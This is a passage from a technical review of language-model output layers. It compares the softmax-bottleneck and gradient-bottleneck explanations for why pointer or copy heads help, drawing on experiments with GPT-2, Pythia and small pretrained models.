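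The sample is small compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes in training, and Izzo leaves open whether the low-rank fit would hold for many more strings. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that tables of the logits that models give to longer continuations are also close to low-rank. But they measured the models' own outputs, which may be simpler than the language the models imitate. Izzo's models did particularly poorly on frequent strings that many different tokens can follow, the kind of context in which Chang and McCallum expect errors. Since the fitted output layer matched the sample so much better, most of the models' error there probably comes from how they compute their hidden states, and so from what they learned in training.

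## The case that the output layer loses training signal

Even if an output layer can express the right probabilities, the model still has to learn to produce them. *Lost in Backpropagation* argues that the output layer harms the model mostly during training, when the error passes back through it to the backbone.

### How the error shrinks

Let g be the error at the V logits (the model's probabilities minus the correct ones) and W the table of the output layer's vectors, with V rows and D columns. The backbone receives

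$$g_h = W^{\top} g = \sum_v g_v w_v$$

which has only D numbers, so many different errors look identical to the backbone. Any error is the sum of a part that reaches the backbone and a part that W<sup>⊤</sup> turns into zeros. Errors that turn entirely into zeros make up the null space.

In the toy sentence "So long and thanks for", the correct next word was "the", and the backbone received an error of (0.21, −0.15). The table shows the two parts of that error, rounded.

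| Token | Error at the logit | Part that reaches the backbone | Part in the null space |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| the | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.60 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.23 | −0.15 |

Training lowers logits whose error is positive and raises those whose error is negative. The full error would mainly raise the logit for "the" and lower the logit for "all". The part of the error that reaches the backbone mainly lowers the logits for "your" and "that", which were already improbable.

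The norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. The error has a norm of 0.82, its null-space part 0.74, and the part that gets through 0.35. The backbone loses 90 per cent of the norm and receives 43 per cent. These shares exceed 100 per cent because the two parts are at right angles, so their squared norms, not their norms, add up to that of the whole error. Measured by squared norm, the loss is 81 per cent.

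### How much real models lose

Godey and Artzi measured how much training signal is lost in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using 10,000 web documents. Between 95 and 99 per cent of the norm fell into the null space. The surviving component has about 14 to 31 per cent of the norm, or 2 to 10 per cent of the squared norm. Murugan describes the same result as 1 to 5 per cent of the norm surviving, which is too low.

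Better-placed output vectors could preserve more of the training signal. In Pythia-1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers, fewer than 1,000 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the error in a batch. But according to *Gradient Bottleneck*, the Hugging Face page where Godey and Artzi released their models, a trained output layer does not learn to preserve these main directions. It loses about as much as a random matrix of the same shape. For hidden states of D numbers and a vocabulary of V tokens, a random matrix keeps on average a share D/V of the squared norm, and so roughly √(D/V) of the norm. If D is 576 and V is 49,152, the part it keeps has about 11 per cent of the original norm and the part it loses has 99.4 per cent (the squares of the two norms add up, so the percentages do not sum to 100). Godey and Artzi later measured a loss of over 99 per cent in a model with these dimensions.

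The signal that survives is also less precise. In Llama-3.1-70B, the entry for the correct token kept its sign, but the largest 5 to 10 entries shrank sharply and improbable tokens took up a larger share. Godey and Artzi also tested GPT-2 on the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." The feedback for "May" also reinforced "Might" and "Must", and the feedback for "1907" reinforced nearby years and the unrelated fragment "metry". This could make it harder to learn exact dates. But some of this spreading is useful because it lets a model apply what it learns about one word to similar words.

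The limit still applies when training on many contexts at once. To first order, one update can change the table of logits by a matrix of rank at most 2D, with up to D from the change in hidden states and up to D from the change in output vectors. For Pythia-1B, 2D is 4,096. The errors have a much higher rank because many tokens are the only observed continuation of some context, as "earth" might be after "down-to-". Reproducing 99.9 per cent of Pythia-1B's error over 500,000 tokens took up to 30,000 directions. But most of those directions contribute little, so the high rank alone does not show how much the compression slows learning.

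### In what sense the signal is lost

The D numbers that reach the backbone are the exact gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. They show how the loss responds to a small change in each of the hidden state's numbers. The null-space part describes changes to the logits that no change to the hidden state could produce. In the toy case, no change to the two-number hidden state could raise "the" by 0.60, lower "all" by 0.40 and raise the other two words by 0.11 and 0.15. The backbone therefore loses no feedback it could have used at that step with those output vectors.

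The null-space part of the error still trains the output layer, because that layer's gradient is g h<sup>⊤</sup>, the full error multiplied by the hidden state. When Murugan removed this part from the output layer's updates in a small model that predicts text byte by byte, leaving the backbone's gradient intact, the validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89. Updates from the null-space part also change the output vectors, which determine what errors can reach the backbone later. The model as a whole therefore still uses the signal that the backbone loses at one step.

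The remaining question is whether the backbone would learn faster with a less compressed signal. Godey and Artzi compared two ways of changing the logits of trained models on batches of 1,024 tokens: adjusting the logits directly, and moving the hidden states along their gradient. For logit changes of the same size, moving the hidden states was orders of magnitude less effective at lowering the loss. But a real language model can't adjust each logit freely, because it has to use the same parameters for all contexts. The comparison therefore measures the compression, but not how much of the difference a better design could recover.

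### Slower pretraining

Godey and Artzi then pretrained eight models with the same six-layer backbone of 1.8 billion parameters. Each hidden state had 4,096 numbers, but in seven of the models the output layer first compressed it to D numbers, with D smaller than 4,096. This table gives the average scores of five of the models on standard tests after about 11 billion training tokens.

| D | Average score |
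|---|---|
| 32 | 41.4 |
| 128 | 44.9 |
| 512 | 47.7 |
| 2,048 | 48.9 |
| 4,096 | 49.4 |

The model with D = 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with D = 32 after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training. The gains shrank as D grew, but doubling it from 2,048 to 4,096 added about half a point.

On their Hugging Face page, Godey and Artzi attribute the whole difference to the gradient bottleneck. The experiment can't establish this, because a smaller D also restricts the probabilities the model can express. Murugan separated the two effects in much smaller models. One version had a narrower output layer, which restricts both the predictions and the gradient. The other left the predictions and the output layer's updates unchanged, and reduced only the number of directions in the gradient sent back. The table shows how much each change increased the validation loss.

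| Model | Directions kept | Narrower signal only | Narrower output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, D = 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Bytes, D = 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Bytes, D = 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Word pieces, D = 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Narrowing only the signal caused between a third and two-thirds of the damage. This suggests a substantial part of the slowdown in the larger experiment came from the restricted predictions. It also shows the backbone learns worse from a poorer signal, as the gradient account requires. But some of the damage may have occurred because Murugan's narrower signal was no longer the exact gradient of the model's predictions. An ordinary output layer always returns the exact gradient, however narrow the layer is. The larger of his two models had only 2.26 million parameters, so the proportions may differ in models of normal size.

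### SpamLang: a simple task that models fail to learn

Godey and Artzi invented a language called SpamLang to test training separately from expressivity. Each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times, so the model only has to output the symbol it has just read. Its output layer can express this for any vocabulary, for example by arranging the symbols' vectors around a circle.

They trained a transformer with 106 million parameters (not counting its word vectors) and hidden states of 576 numbers on 41 million tokens of SpamLang. With small vocabularies, the model learned the task at most learning rates, which set the size of each training step. As the vocabulary grew, the model became more sensitive to the learning rate, and with 131,072 symbols it failed at every rate they tried. When they gave the models one symbol to continue, the model with 16,384 symbols kept repeating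 it, while the model with 131,072 immediately switched to others.

A simplified calculation shows how a larger vocabulary could cause this. Suppose the output vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in 576 dimensions. Moving the hidden state one unit along the correct symbol's vector raises that symbol's logit by 1. It also shifts every other logit up or down, typically by 1/√576, or about 0.04. The combined norm of these side effects is 1.3 with 1,024 symbols and 15 with 131,072, so with the larger vocabulary the intended change is a small part of the total.

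Murugan offers another explanation, that the models saw each symbol in too few sequences. With the largest vocabulary, each symbol occurred about 300 times, but in only about five sequences. Murugan trained a simple model to learn a fixed, shuffled pairing of symbols, always showing it each symbol 128 times. Accuracy was 100 per cent when the 128 occurrences came from separate one-symbol sequences, but 26.6 per cent when they came from two sequences of 64.

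However, this test changes the task. A model has to memorise a shuffled pairing symbol by symbol, whereas repetition is one rule that could also apply to rarely seen symbols. Such a rule should be easiest to learn when a model uses the same vectors to read and output symbols. Godey and Artzi tried sharing the vectors and found no strong effect, which suggests that a shortage of examples is not the whole explanation. They later found that models with a copy head solve SpamLang at every vocabulary size tested, but both explanations predict this, since a pointer does not have to learn each symbol separately.

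Murugan also enlarged the output layer of a byte-level model from 256 to 4,096 entries by adding outputs that were never correct. The loss stayed at about 2.26. This is a weak test of the gradient account because a model soon learns to give unused outputs almost no probability, after which they contribute almost nothing to the error.

### How a pointer provides a second route

A pointer scores the t positions in the context instead of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Let u<sub>j</sub> be its score for position j and α<sub>j</sub> the resulting weight. Leaving aside the gate, the error at position j when the correct token is w is

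$$\frac{\partial\,(-\ln p(w))}{\partial u_j} = \rho\,(\alpha_j - r_j)$$

Here ρ is the fraction of w's probability that comes from copying. If position j holds w, r<sub>j</sub> is that position's share of the pointer's total weight on w. Otherwise r<sub>j</sub> is zero.

In the source text "Buhari defeated Jonathan Buhari", the weights were 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. If "Buhari" is the correct word and only copying can produce it, ρ is 1 and the errors are −0.21, 0.10, 0.20 and −0.09. That is one number for each of the four positions, while an output layer with 50,000 words would have an error of 50,000 numbers.

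The pointer's error also passes back through a table of vectors, but this table has one row per position. Godey and Artzi found that the pointer loses about as much as a random matrix of the same shape, far less than the output layer loses. With hidden states of 576 numbers, a random matrix with 2,048 rows would keep about 53 per cent of the norm, compared with 11 per cent for one with 49,152 rows. They measured the pointer keeping up to 85 per cent at early positions. The pointer also sends a gradient directly to the hidden states at earlier positions, including both occurrences of "Buhari".

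These percentages do not measure how strong the pointer's signal is. If the correct token is not in the context, ρ is zero and this formula gives no error to backpropagate. Even when the token is in the context, the signal is weak if the output layer supplies most of the token's probability.

Murugan tried several other ways of sending more of the error to the backbone, including random return matrices, extra routes into earlier layers and additional prediction losses. None reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. This is only indirect evidence against pointers, because most of these methods added feedback without changing how the model makes its final prediction, whereas a pointer changes the prediction and its signal is part of the exact gradient.

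### Where the two accounts differ

If the output layer's main problem is limited expressivity, a better layer should help most where the model needs probabilities that the old one could not produce. If the main problem is the gradient, learning should be slower even when the layer can produce the right probabilities. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (2026), Basri and Jacobs show that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. The same kind of matrix discards most of the error during backpropagation, so an output layer could be adequate for prediction but poor for training.

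The accounts also disagree about mixtures of softmaxes, which can express more distributions but still compute them all from one hidden state. *Lost in Backpropagation* points out that the error must still pass back through the D numbers in that state, so a mixture does not remove the gradient bottleneck, although some designs might lose less of the signal than others.

Adding a pointer after pretraining immediately widens the range of probabilities a model can express. If limited expressivity is the main problem, this should bring much of the benefit without retraining the model from the start. Godey and Artzi argue that it cannot fully make up for the poorer training signal the backbone received during pretraining. Chang and colleagues improved pretrained models by adding new output components, but they also trained the models further, which gave the backbone time to benefit from the new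 gradient. A fair test would compare adding the same pointer before and after pretraining, with equal total training.

Tokens that the model does not copy provide another test. A pointer that gets almost no weight barely changes the probabilities the model can express, so under the expressivity account these predictions should improve little. Under the gradient account, they should improve too, because the backbone is better trained. Godey and Artzi grouped tokens by the probability their 1.7-billion-parameter models assigned to the copy token. The models with a copy head had a lower average loss in every group, including the one where this probability was close to zero. This is difficult to explain by expressivity alone, but it doesn't establish that the gradient is responsible, because the copy-head models also had fewer induction heads, which may have left their backbones more capacity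 for other predictions.

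## Does the gain remain when the pointer is taken away?

If a pointer helps because it gives direct access to the source, most of the gain should disappear when the model can no longer use the positions of earlier words. Chang and colleagues tested this with the context partition, which still scores context words separately from the rest of the vocabulary but ignores their positions.

### Two hidden vectors in place of one

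The context partition multiplies the model's final state q by two learned matrices to get two vectors, f<sub>C</sub> for words that have already occurred in the context and f<sub>V</sub> for all others:

$$\text{logit}(x) = \begin{cases} f_C \cdot w_x & \text{if } x \text{ is in the context} \\ f_V \cdot w_x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The word vectors w<sub>x</sub> are the usual fixed ones. Apart from the two matrices, the model needs only a list of the words in the text so far, which is enough to separate "king" and "woman" from "queen" and "man" in the jester's story. The groups in a context partition change with the text, whereas Chang and McCallum had earlier divided the vocabulary into fixed groups, for example by putting every fourth word in the same group.

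Chang and colleagues also built a pointer that differs from the partition as little as possible. It gives each word in the context a local vector e<sub>x</sub>, which is the average of the transformed states at the n<sub>x</sub> positions where the word occurred:

$$e_x = \frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i:\,x_i = x} L\,q_i, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = f_V \cdot w_x + f_P \cdot e_x$$

Here L is a learned matrix and f<sub>P</sub> is another vector computed from the current state. Words outside the context keep the score f<sub>V</sub> · w<sub>x</sub>.

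Because this model averages the scores of a word's positions, it cannot single out one occurrence. Suppose a word occurs twice, with scores of 4 and 0. Their average, 2, contributes a factor of e², or 7.4. A pointer that treats positions separately, as CopyNet does, would add e⁴ and e⁰ to get 55.6. Chang and colleagues therefore also tested simplified versions of the pointer sentinel and the pointer-generator, which score each position separately.

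### The GPT-2 results

Chang and colleagues started from pretrained GPT-2 models and continued training them on Wikipedia and web text in 200-token sequences. They initialized the new components so that each model at first behaved almost exactly like the original. In the main comparison, every design also received an enlarged hidden input, which appends a compressed version of nine states to the final hidden state. The nine states come from the last three positions in each of the last three layers. This doubles the length of q, which lets vectors such as f<sub>C</sub> and f<sub>V</sub> vary more independently.

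The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia, all with the enlarged input. The reranker partition uses separate hidden vectors for the words with the highest ordinary scores (one for the top 20 and another for the rest of the top 100), whether or not those words are in the context.

| Output design | GPT-2 Small | Gain | GPT-2 Medium | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output layer | 24.08 | | 20.07 | |
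| Reranker partition | 23.93 | 0.15 | 19.89 | 0.18 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 23.82 | 0.26 | 19.86 | 0.21 |
| Context partition | 23.56 | 0.52 | 19.83 | 0.24 |
| Local word vectors | 23.66 | 0.42 | 19.90 | 0.17 |
| Pointer sentinel | 23.53 | 0.55 | 19.87 | 0.20 |
| Pointer-generator | 23.43 | 0.65 | 19.89 | 0.18 |
| Context partition, local vectors and reranker | 23.42 | 0.66 | 19.71 | 0.36 |

In GPT-2 Small, the context partition achieved 95 per cent of the pointer sentinel's gain and 80 per cent of the pointer-generator's. In GPT-2 Medium, it did slightly better than every pointer. Results on web text were similar. In the small model, the partition and the pointer sentinel both lowered perplexity from 18.74 to 18.48.

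Chang and colleagues concluded that most of the pointer's benefit in these models does not come from attention to earlier positions. In a poster, they extend this conclusion to summarisation and credit the benefit mainly to breaking the softmax bottleneck. For a simple design, they recommend using only the context partition.

They also cite the effect of the enlarged input as support, because on their account a pointer should benefit from hidden vectors that can move more freely. The enlarged input lowered the pointer sentinel's perplexity by 0.26, from 23.79 to 23.53. But it also lowered the ordinary output layer's perplexity by 0.20, from 24.28 to 24.08, so only 0.06 of the sentinel's improvement is specific to the pointer.

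### Two possible answers

Chang and colleagues also used the templates with two correct answers, such as the one about visiting Paris and Germany. If the partition solves the parallelogram problem, it should make opposite corners about as easy to predict as neighbouring ones. The table shows GPT-2 Small's perplexities.

| Relation | Opposite corners, ordinary | Opposite corners, partition | Neighbours, ordinary | Neighbours, partition |
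|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals and countries | 3.36 | 2.19 | 2.61 | 2.13 |
| Capitals of the world | 1.94 | 1.62 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Cities and states | 2.32 | 1.87 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Family words | 3.09 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 2.07 |

With the partition, opposite corners are almost as easy as neighbours in all four relations, including the family words, where a mixture of softmaxes made the perplexity worse (3.59 for opposite corners). So the model can solve the king and woman problem without pointing. Chang and colleagues didn't report results for a pointer on its own in this test, so we can't tell whether it would have done better. The templates also suit the partition unusually well, because both answers always appear in a short context and the interfering words do not.

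### Names

Perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which are not names. To compare the designs on names, Chang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the first 20, 70 or 120 words of Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 50. They measured how much the proper nouns in its text overlapped with those in the prompt and in the real continuation.

| Output design | Overlap with names in the prompt | Overlap with names in the real continuation |
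|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output layer | 14.84 | 7.49 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 15.49 | 7.70 |
| Context partition | 17.05 | 7.89 |
| Pointer-generator | 17.87 | 8.05 |
| Pointer sentinel | 18.21 | 8.16 |

The partition increased the number of copied names by about two-thirds as much as the pointer sentinel did, and the number of names that matched the real text by 60 per cent as much. The pointer therefore keeps an advantage on names, which it was originally meant to help with, even though the two designs have nearly the same perplexity.

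The partition presumably makes up the difference on other words. For example, it could avoid repetition because, unlike the two pointers, it can lower the scores of words in the context. When Chang and colleagues counted all words, not just names, the partition's text matched the real continuation slightly better than the sentinel's (23.12 against 22.85). Equal perplexities do not mean that both designs improved the same predictions, so the partition's result does not fully explain the pointer's.

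### What the partition leaves in place

The context partition removes pointing, but it still gives the output layer the set of words that have already occurred. A model that raises the scores of those words as a group is copying crudely, without information about where each word was or what surrounded it. The experiment therefore rules out attention to positions as the main cause of the gain in GPT-2, but not access to the source text more broadly.

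The reranker partition and the mixture of softmaxes help separate these effects, because both add hidden vectors without using the list of context words. In GPT-2 Small, they achieved 29 and 50 per cent of the context partition's gain, which suggests that the list contributed much of it. In GPT-2 Medium, they achieved 75 and 88 per cent, and the mixture did as well as the pointers. The medium model's results therefore support the softmax bottleneck explanation more strongly, although all its gains were small. A partition with a random list of the same length would be a more direct control.

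### The same designs trained from scratch

Godey and Artzi obtained a very different result in October 2026. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens, changing only the output design. The table gives perplexities on held-out web text of the kind used in training and on PDF documents, which the models had not trained on. In the windowed models, each layer could attend only to the last 256 tokens.

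| Output design | Web text | PDFs | Web text, windowed | PDFs, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output layer | 16.34 | 14.25 | 16.88 | 16.52 |
| Reranker partition | 16.58 | 14.28 | 17.12 | 16.61 |
| Context partition | 16.25 | 13.88 | 16.71 | 15.66 |
| Pointer partition (local word vectors) | 16.19 | 13.81 | 16.54 | 14.96 |
| Sigmoid-gated pointer | 15.94 | 13.39 | 16.20 | 14.25 |
| Shared softmax | 15.88 | 13.32 | 16.09 | 13.82 |
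| Copy-Paste head | 15.85 | 13.31 | 16.02 | 13.82 |

On web text with full attention, the context partition recovered 0.09 of the Copy-Paste head's gain of 0.49 (18 per cent), and the pointer partition recovered 31 per cent. Godey and Artzi ran each of these designs once, but when they repeated their main models with three random seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.04. The gap of 0.31 between the context partition and the sigmoid-gated pointer is too large to be chance.

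The partition did better on the PDFs, where it recovered 39 per cent of the gain. The windowed models also show that the list of context words is informative in itself. On PDFs, an ordinary windowed model had a perplexity 2.27 points higher than an ordinary model with full attention, and the context partition closed 0.86 points of that gap. Its list includes words that have left the window, so it restored some access to the earlier text without pointing to it.

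The two studies found similar gains from pointers. The pointer-generator lowered perplexity by 2.7 per cent in GPT-2 Small, and the similar sigmoid-gated pointer lowered it by 2.4 per cent in the 135-million-parameter model. The results for the context partition differed more, with a reduction of 2.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small and 0.6 per cent in the 135-million-parameter model.

### Why the results differ

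Godey and Artzi point to gating as the explanation, saying that the combined method of Chang and colleagues has no gate and forces the model to copy whenever it can. The claim about forced copying is too strong, because the method can also make context words less likely, as when it avoids naming a sport twice. The missing gate cannot explain the result either, because the shared softmax has no separate gate and came within 0.03 of the Copy-Paste head.

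Their version of the partitions is also simpler than the original. It uses only the final hidden state instead of the enlarged hidden input, which ties f<sub>C</sub> and f<sub>V</sub> more closely together. In GPT-2 Small, however, the enlarged input added only 0.06 to 0.07 to the pointers' lead over the ordinary output layer. If it matters about as much to the partition, leaving it out explains little of the shortfall. The pointers in the 2026 comparison were also limited to the final hidden state.

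Chang and colleagues had set the starting values of the pointer partition's matrices to almost zero (10<sup>−10</sup> times the identity matrix) to avoid disturbing a trained model. Godey and Artzi also changed this, using 10<sup>−3</sup> so that the pointer would become active within their training budget. The pointer partition may still have started slowly, and it averages over occurrences, which blurs exact matches. Neither problem affects the context partition, which has no local vectors.

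The difference between continued training and pretraining is a more plausible cause. GPT-2 already had a trained backbone and a settled arrangement of word vectors, including the parallelograms, and Chang and colleagues trained it further at a low learning rate. A second hidden vector can work around that arrangement immediately. A model trained from scratch can adapt its word vectors and backbone to each other, so an ordinary output layer may leave fewer conflicts for the partition to fix.

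Pretraining also gives a better training signal more time to have an effect, and the context partition barely improves that signal. Let g<sub>x</sub> again be the error at the logit of word x. With M<sub>C</sub> and M<sub>V</sub> for the matrices that produce f<sub>C</sub> and f<sub>V</sub>, the final state receives

$$M_C^{\top}\sum_{x \text{ in context}} g_x w_x \;+\; M_V^{\top}\sum_{x \text{ not in context}} g_x w_x$$

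In the version that Godey and Artzi tested, this sum has D numbers, as it does with an ordinary output layer. For any one context, the partition is equivalent to an ordinary layer whose word vectors have each been multiplied by one of two matrices. It can express more across contexts because the groups change, but it still compresses the error from the vocabulary to D numbers. The gradient account therefore predicts a small gain from the partition in pretraining, and Godey and Artzi found one. They got a similar perplexity, 16.22, from a Copy-Paste head whose gradient could not reach the backbone.

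The gradient account fits the pointer partition's result less well. The partition's local vectors do send a signal back to earlier positions, yet it recovered less than a third of the gain. The averaging and the slow start may explain this, but Godey and Artzi did not test them separately.

Context length could also matter. The GPT-2 models were trained on 200 tokens at a time, and the 135-million-parameter models on 2,048. A list of the words in 200 tokens is short, so it helps narrow the choice of the next word. A list drawn from 2,048 tokens contains most of the common words and many others, so it narrows the choice much less, and knowing where a word occurred becomes more useful.

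### Pointing without learning to point

Godey and Artzi also tried the reverse, adding a pointing component, a cache of the kind Wan and colleagues studied, to finished models without further training. When they tuned the cache's weight on held-out text, the best value was at most 0.002, which nearly switches it off. The perplexity of their full-attention model with 1.7 billion parameters stayed at 9.17, compared with 9.06 for the model they had pretrained with a Copy-Paste head.

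Wan and colleagues found that a cache contributed little even when they trained the model with it. They attribute this to the usual training, which gives the cache only indirect feedback, so relevant earlier states don't reliably score higher than irrelevant ones. They added a training loss that pulls the current state towards earlier states with the same next word and ranks the others by how similar their words are.

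Both results are consistent with Chang and colleagues' claim that looking back at positions helps little by itself. They also count against a simple version of the softmax bottleneck account. A cache lifts the rank limit as soon as it is attached, but the already trained models gained almost nothing from it. The model needs training before its hidden states suit the new component.

### A test with shopping and films

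In *To Copy, or not to Copy*, Chang, Agarwal and McCallum (2024) tested the context partition in recommender systems, which predict the next item in a user's history, such as a product, a film or a place. Their output layers have the same form as a language model's, with one fixed vector per item. If a customer keeps buying nappies and apple juice, the hidden vector has to lie between the vectors for those two items and may end up close to the one for apple-flavoured baby food.

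The study used 12 datasets, five with repeated items and seven without. It compared the partition with RepeatNet, a recommender with a pointer modelled on CopyNet. The table shows geometric means of a score out of 100, which is higher when the correct item ranks nearer the top of the ten recommendations. All the designs use the same kind of recurrent network.

| Output design | Datasets with repeats | Datasets without repeats |
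|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output layer | 31.20 | 4.85 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 31.27 | 4.81 |
| Ordinary layer, repeats banned afterwards | 10.06 | 5.52 |
| Context partition | 33.55 | 5.75 |
| Context partition with local item vectors | 33.80 | 5.76 |
| RepeatNet | 33.41 | 5.63 |

The partition matched RepeatNet with a third of the parameters, and adding local vectors to it improved results little further. Chang and colleagues concluded that RepeatNet's gain comes mainly from scoring repeated items separately, not from attention. The partition brought similar improvements in a transformer recommender, from 31.60 to 33.59 with repeats and from 4.79 to 5.57 without.

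The average somewhat overstates how well the partition does against RepeatNet, because one dataset lowers RepeatNet's mean. On that dataset, of algebra exercises, RepeatNet scored 77.4, well below even the ordinary output layer at 85.1. On the other four datasets with repeats, the partition achieved between 70 and 101 per cent of RepeatNet's gain. Most of the gain therefore remains without a pointer, but RepeatNet differs from the other models in more than its pointer, so this comparison isolates the pointer's effect less well than the one in GPT-2.

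On the datasets without repeats, where a model should avoid recommending anything in the user's history, a simple rule that bans repeats achieved about three-quarters of the partition's gain with no change to the model. The mixture of softmaxes, which has extra hidden vectors but no list of the user's past items, achieved none of the gain. These two results suggest that knowing which items are in the history matters at least as much as having a second vector, although Chang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the softmax bottleneck.

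These recommenders were trained from scratch, so the partition can help without a pretrained model. But their output layers were far narrower, relative to the number of choices, than a language model's. On the largest dataset, a hidden state of 32 numbers had to rank 2.3 million books, while Godey and Artzi's model had 576 numbers for 49,152 tokens. A second hidden vector therefore has much more room to improve such a system.

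## Does the gain remain when the output layer is no longer the obstacle?

Chang and colleagues removed the pointer and kept a more flexible output layer, whereas Godey and Artzi kept the pointer, which they call a Copy-Paste head, and removed the bottleneck they believe it bypasses. Judging these experiments requires knowing how much the head helps in an ordinary model.

### How much the copy head helps

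Godey and Artzi pretrained pairs of models, one with the head and one without, on educational web text. Models with 135 million and 360 million parameters were trained on 20 billion tokens, and models with 1.7 billion parameters on 200 billion. Some models attended to the whole context, some attended only to the last 256 tokens, and hybrid models mixed both kinds of layer. The table gives perplexities on held-out web text, with different test documents for the two sizes.

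| Model | Ordinary | With copy head | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million, full attention | 16.33 | 15.83 | 3.1% |
| 135 million, hybrid | 16.37 | 15.84 | 3.2% |
| 135 million, windowed | 16.89 | 16.02 | 5.2% |
| 1.7 billion, full attention | 9.17 | 9.06 | 1.2% |
| 1.7 billion, hybrid | 9.20 | 9.06 | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion, windowed | 9.65 | 9.24 | 4.2% |

The windowed models gained most because the pointer also gives them access to text that their layers cannot attend to. At 1.7 billion parameters, the windowed model gained 0.41 points and the full-attention model gained 0.11, so access to that text may account for up to three-quarters of the windowed model's gain. The full-attention models' gains are therefore a better measure of how much the pointer helps with the output layer.

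The gain was smaller in the larger model. The gradient account predicts this, because the hidden state grows from 576 to 2,048 dimensions while the vocabulary stays at 49,152, so the output layer loses less of the signal. But the larger model was also trained on ten times as much text, so it may have learned to copy better with attention, which would leave less for a pointer to add.

At 1.7 billion parameters, the full-attention model with a copy head reached the ordinary model's final loss with about 80 per cent of the training, and the windowed-attention model with a copy head did so with about half. The copy head raised average accuracy on seven standard tests by 0.4 to 0.9 points. In models fine-tuned on instructions, it raised the average score on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests from 24.2 to 26.4 with full attention and from 18.9 to 24.0 with windowed attention.

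The 135-million-parameter models were trained only on English, and the copy head's relative gains were far larger on other languages. It lowered perplexity by about 2 per cent on general English web text, but by 14 per cent on Arabic and 22 per cent on Mandarin. Godey and Artzi suggest that copying helps more when a model predicts the next token less well. The result supports the view that the gain comes from direct access to the source, since a better-trained backbone would not obviously help more in Mandarin than in English.

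A question-answering experiment also shows that models can use documents through the pointer alone. Godey and Artzi fine-tuned models in which the question and answer could not attend to the documents, so only the pointer had access to them. With five irrelevant paragraphs mixed in, these models kept 90 to 97 per cent of the accuracy they had with normal attention. Ordinary models that could access the documents only through their last layer got 14 per cent of the answers exactly right, about the same as a model that never saw the documents.

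The copy head does not make up for every weakness in the backbone. In the test with a number hidden in filler text, the full-attention models with and without the copy head nearly always found the number in inputs up to their training length of 4,096 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, the copy head raised accuracy from 48 to 84 per cent, but at 16,000 tokens and above both models failed completely.

The head added only 1 to 4 per cent to the time needed to generate each token, and its stored keys added 2 per cent to the memory that the 1.7-billion-parameter model needs for its context. Keys of 64 numbers worked as well as keys of 576 in the small windowed model.

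Godey and Artzi did not measure factuality or faithfulness. Their closest test is summarisation in LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks. The copy head lowered the full-attention model's average summarisation score from 11.8 to 10.2 and raised the windowed model's from 6.4 to 10.8. These scores measure only overlap with a reference summary.

### What each explanation predicts

Four further results bear on why the head helps. The three main explanations make different predictions about them.

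| Experiment | Direct access to the source | Limited expressivity | Lost training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the pointer's gradient from reaching the backbone | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain disappears |
| Make the vocabulary smaller than the hidden state | The gain remains | The gain disappears | The gain disappears |
| Train on SpamLang with a large vocabulary | The pointer helps | The pointer is not needed | The pointer helps |
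| Look only at tokens the model does not copy | Little gain | Little gain | Some gain |

The results matched the last column in all four cases, which is good evidence for the gradient account over these two rivals. But each result could also have causes that are not in the table.

### Blocking the pointer's gradient

In a full-attention model with 135 million parameters, Godey and Artzi blocked gradients from the pointer's queries and keys to the backbone, so the pointer's errors no longer changed the hidden states it read. The pointer still learned its two matrices and took part in every prediction, and the backbone could still learn from the output layer when to choose the copy token.

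The table shows how far each version was ahead of the ordinary model during training, in nats per token.

| Training tokens | Normal copy head | Gradient blocked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.070 | 0.029 | 41% |
| 5 billion | 0.040 | 0.010 | 25% |
| 20 billion | 0.031 | 0.008 | 26% |

The blocked pointer was most useful early on, when the backbone still handled repetition badly. The model then learned to use it less, and by the end copying had an average weight of 0.036, compared with 0.091 in the normal version.

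Each version was trained only once. The final perplexity was 15.85 with the normal copy head and 16.22 with the blocked one, a gap about ten times the largest standard deviation that Godey and Artzi found between random seeds. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the loss of most of the gain. The share of the gain that remained is less certain. The blocked model's perplexity was 0.12 points lower than the ordinary model's, and an error of 0.04 either way would put that share between about 16 and 33 per cent.

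The normal and blocked models have the same architecture, so they can express the same predictions, and both can point at the same text. Neither expressivity nor access alone can explain why one did so much better, so the difference must come from what the backbone learned.

The backbone could have learned more because the pointer's signal is less compressed, as Godey and Artzi argue. But it could also have learned something specific to pointing, since the pointer's keys have to record which word came before each position. A backbone trained only through the output layer is less likely to keep this information in its final hidden state, which that layer uses to predict the next word. With the gradient blocked, the pointer can use only the information that is already there. Any component that cannot train its inputs would have this problem, even if the output layer lost no signal.

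Godey and Artzi accept part of this, writing that the pointer's gradient helps the backbone represent the features it needs for copying. The experiment therefore shows that the pointer has to train the backbone to bring most of its benefit, but it doesn't show that compression in the output layer is the reason. Giving the blocked pointer a few trainable layers of its own could help separate these explanations. If it then recovered the gain, the benefit would come from features for copying and not from a better signal to the rest of the model.

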